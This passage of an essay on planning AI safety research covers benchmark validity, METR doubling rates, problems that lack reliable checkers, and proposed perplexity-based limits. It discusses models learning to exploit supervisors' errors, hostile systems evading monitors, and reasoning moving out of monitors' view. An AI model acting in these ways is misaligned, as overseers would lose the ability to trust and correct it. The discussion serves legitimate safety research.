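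A planning committee of eight drafted the Singapore Consensus and revised it after comments from more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from most of the leading American AI companies. Song and colleagues sort the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. They also identify work that rivals could usefully share, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. The chip manufacturers cooperated on a similar basis, but they agreed on dates and performance, whereas the Singapore document sets no deadlines and does not rank its topics as an astronomy survey would. It was meant to collect points of broad agreement, so it is a poor guide to the questions that divide Wentworth from his critics.

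### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Common tasks worked for speech and for proteins without a complete theory, so they might seem the most promising format for AI safety. A common task for safety needs a score that improves when systems become safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether the field's benchmarks meet that requirement.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" gave each of a large set of models a single capability score by combining its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. It then calculated the correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark. Scores on many of these benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, rose closely with general capability. Others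 did not, and more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, meaning they had more of it.

A safety benchmark can still be valid if its scores correlate highly with capability, since a more capable model may really make fewer mistakes. But a correlation of 0.9 leaves only 19% of the variation in safety scores unexplained by capability (1 − 0.9²). A company could raise its score just by training a more capable model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues recommended benchmarks less correlated with capability.

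A low correlation with capability is not enough either, because random noise would also have one. Later work suggests that this is a practical concern. Song and colleagues cite research in which tests of an AI system's values gave very different results depending on simple details of their design. Anthropic says its own alignment measurements focus on "relatively surface-level properties", which it considers sufficient for current chatbots but not for future systems in situations that nobody can anticipate. The word error rate helped speech researchers, who knew what their systems were supposed to produce. Safety researchers would have to settle that before a shared score could help them in the same way.

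### How fast the target moves

The chip planners could look 15 years ahead partly because chip technology changed at a steady pace. If the density of components doubles every two years, it increases about 180 times in 15 years.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate:

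7.5 doublings × 3.6 months = 27 months

The 2001 chip roadmap planned for somewhat slower progress. Its targets for memory cell area amount to about six doublings in 15 years. At METR's rate, six doublings would take 22 months. The best public models can already complete some tasks that take a person 27 hours. Another 7.5 doublings would raise that to about 4,900 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work.

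This arithmetic suggests how quickly a research plan could go out of date, but the two quantities are not equivalent. A doubling of density always means twice as many components in the same area. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, like the degrees on a temperature scale.

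The doubling time looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would put the 27 months between about 24 and 30. The task lengths are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

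Results on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap is unsurprising because office work is messier than a test, but its size makes it risky to base a safety plan's dates on METR's chart alone.

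The most important difference is that planners chose chip density as a goal, while safety researchers don't control task length. Task length measures what models can do, not how hard they are to supervise, so a supervision method might keep working through many doublings or fail after one. For example, many researchers had planned to monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

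Researchers do not work faster as the models they study improve. A four-year doctorate spans 13 doublings at METR's rate, so a student whose topic depends on the details of current models may finish with a thesis about obsolete ones.

### If AI solves whatever has a checker

AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Reinforcement learning is especially effective on such problems because it needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. If AI comes to solve most problems that have a reliable check, the safety problems without one will delay the rest of the work. The table sorts some of the problems on Anthropic's list by whether they have such a check.

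| Problem | Possible checker | What the checker leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers | Whether attackers succeed | Whether the answers would help anyone to do real harm |
| Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | Whether testers can recover it | Whether a better method would recover it |
| Monitor an AI system that might be hostile | Whether testers' attempts at sabotage get through | Whether a hostile system would find other methods |
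| Supervise work that experts cannot judge | Tasks with answers hidden from the supervisor | Whether the method works when nobody knows the answer |
| Predict how a model will behave once it could do great harm | None that is safe to run | Almost everything |

Researchers can often make answers to a problem checkable by building an artificial version of it. For example, some experiments imitate a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, such as GPT-4 on answers from GPT-2, and then score it against correct answers that neither model saw in training. If the strong model outperforms the weaker one, it has done more than copy the weaker model's mistakes.

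The artificial version leaves out the hardest part, which is that nobody knows what reward a model would receive if its supervisors never made mistakes in the case that worries researchers. Anthropic calls this reward R* and the reward the model receives in training R. A model that understands people well enough can predict R − R*, the supervisors' errors, and learn to exploit them. This is the discrepancy D from Goodhart's law, except that the system under test may be looking for it. In an experiment, researchers can see the model exploiting these errors because they know R*.

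The evidence from 2026 on AI doing safety research is thin, but it fits this division. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first failure matters more because designing a good test means creating a checker. If models cannot yet do that, they cannot turn the problems in the lower rows of the table into ones like those in the upper rows.

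AI already does much of the work in some smaller projects. It wrote nearly all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's chart. The author and the AI developed the ideas together, and the author wrote the article. By contrast, the estimates of effort in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* had no checker. When ChatGPT and Claude both did further research, ChatGPT gave consistently higher figures, even though they used much of the same data on the size of the field. The essay found no clear reason for this.

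Cheap AI labour could make Wentworth's problem worse. Thousands of agents could quickly produce results like Bob's, and a funder who counts results would see what looked like rapid progress. Cheap labour could also help if researchers used the time it saved to work on problems that have no checker, but Alice would still need someone willing to pay her for months of work with nothing to show.

### Limits based on perplexity

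In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a metric for the whole industry, much as the chip roadmaps had used line widths. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The usual formula for its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss, is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which on this formula corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 50%.

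Under the proposal, developers would commit not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for labs to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up.

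Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but objected to basing a limit on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

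Kaplan also argues that companies could evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on one stage of training would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

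Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same test text.

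Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the metric useful despite such problems. But he observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved greatly through later stages of training. He also quotes a remark by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A limit can still be useful as a warning, but developers cannot use it to predict what a new model will be able to do.

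Comparing perplexity limits with the chip roadmaps, which neither company's proposal does, suggests a further difficulty. Manufacturers wanted to reach the line-width targets, and their customers would notice if they had not. A perplexity limit would restrict companies, so one close to the limit would gain by appearing further away. Manufacturers also could not ignore a red entry in a roadmap, because they could not produce a memory cell that nobody knew how to make. A developer that reached a perplexity limit without adequate monitoring could still train the next model.

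Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning has a precedent in computing, where chipmakers turned to multiple processors once clock speeds stopped rising. A limit on pretraining loss would give AI companies a similar reason to switch methods. Tracking several measures, as both companies suggest, would make such a switch harder to hide. Someone would also need to check whether the milestone for lifting a limit had been met. Otherwise, developers could disagree about when it was safe to continue, even if they had agreed on the exact loss at which to stop.
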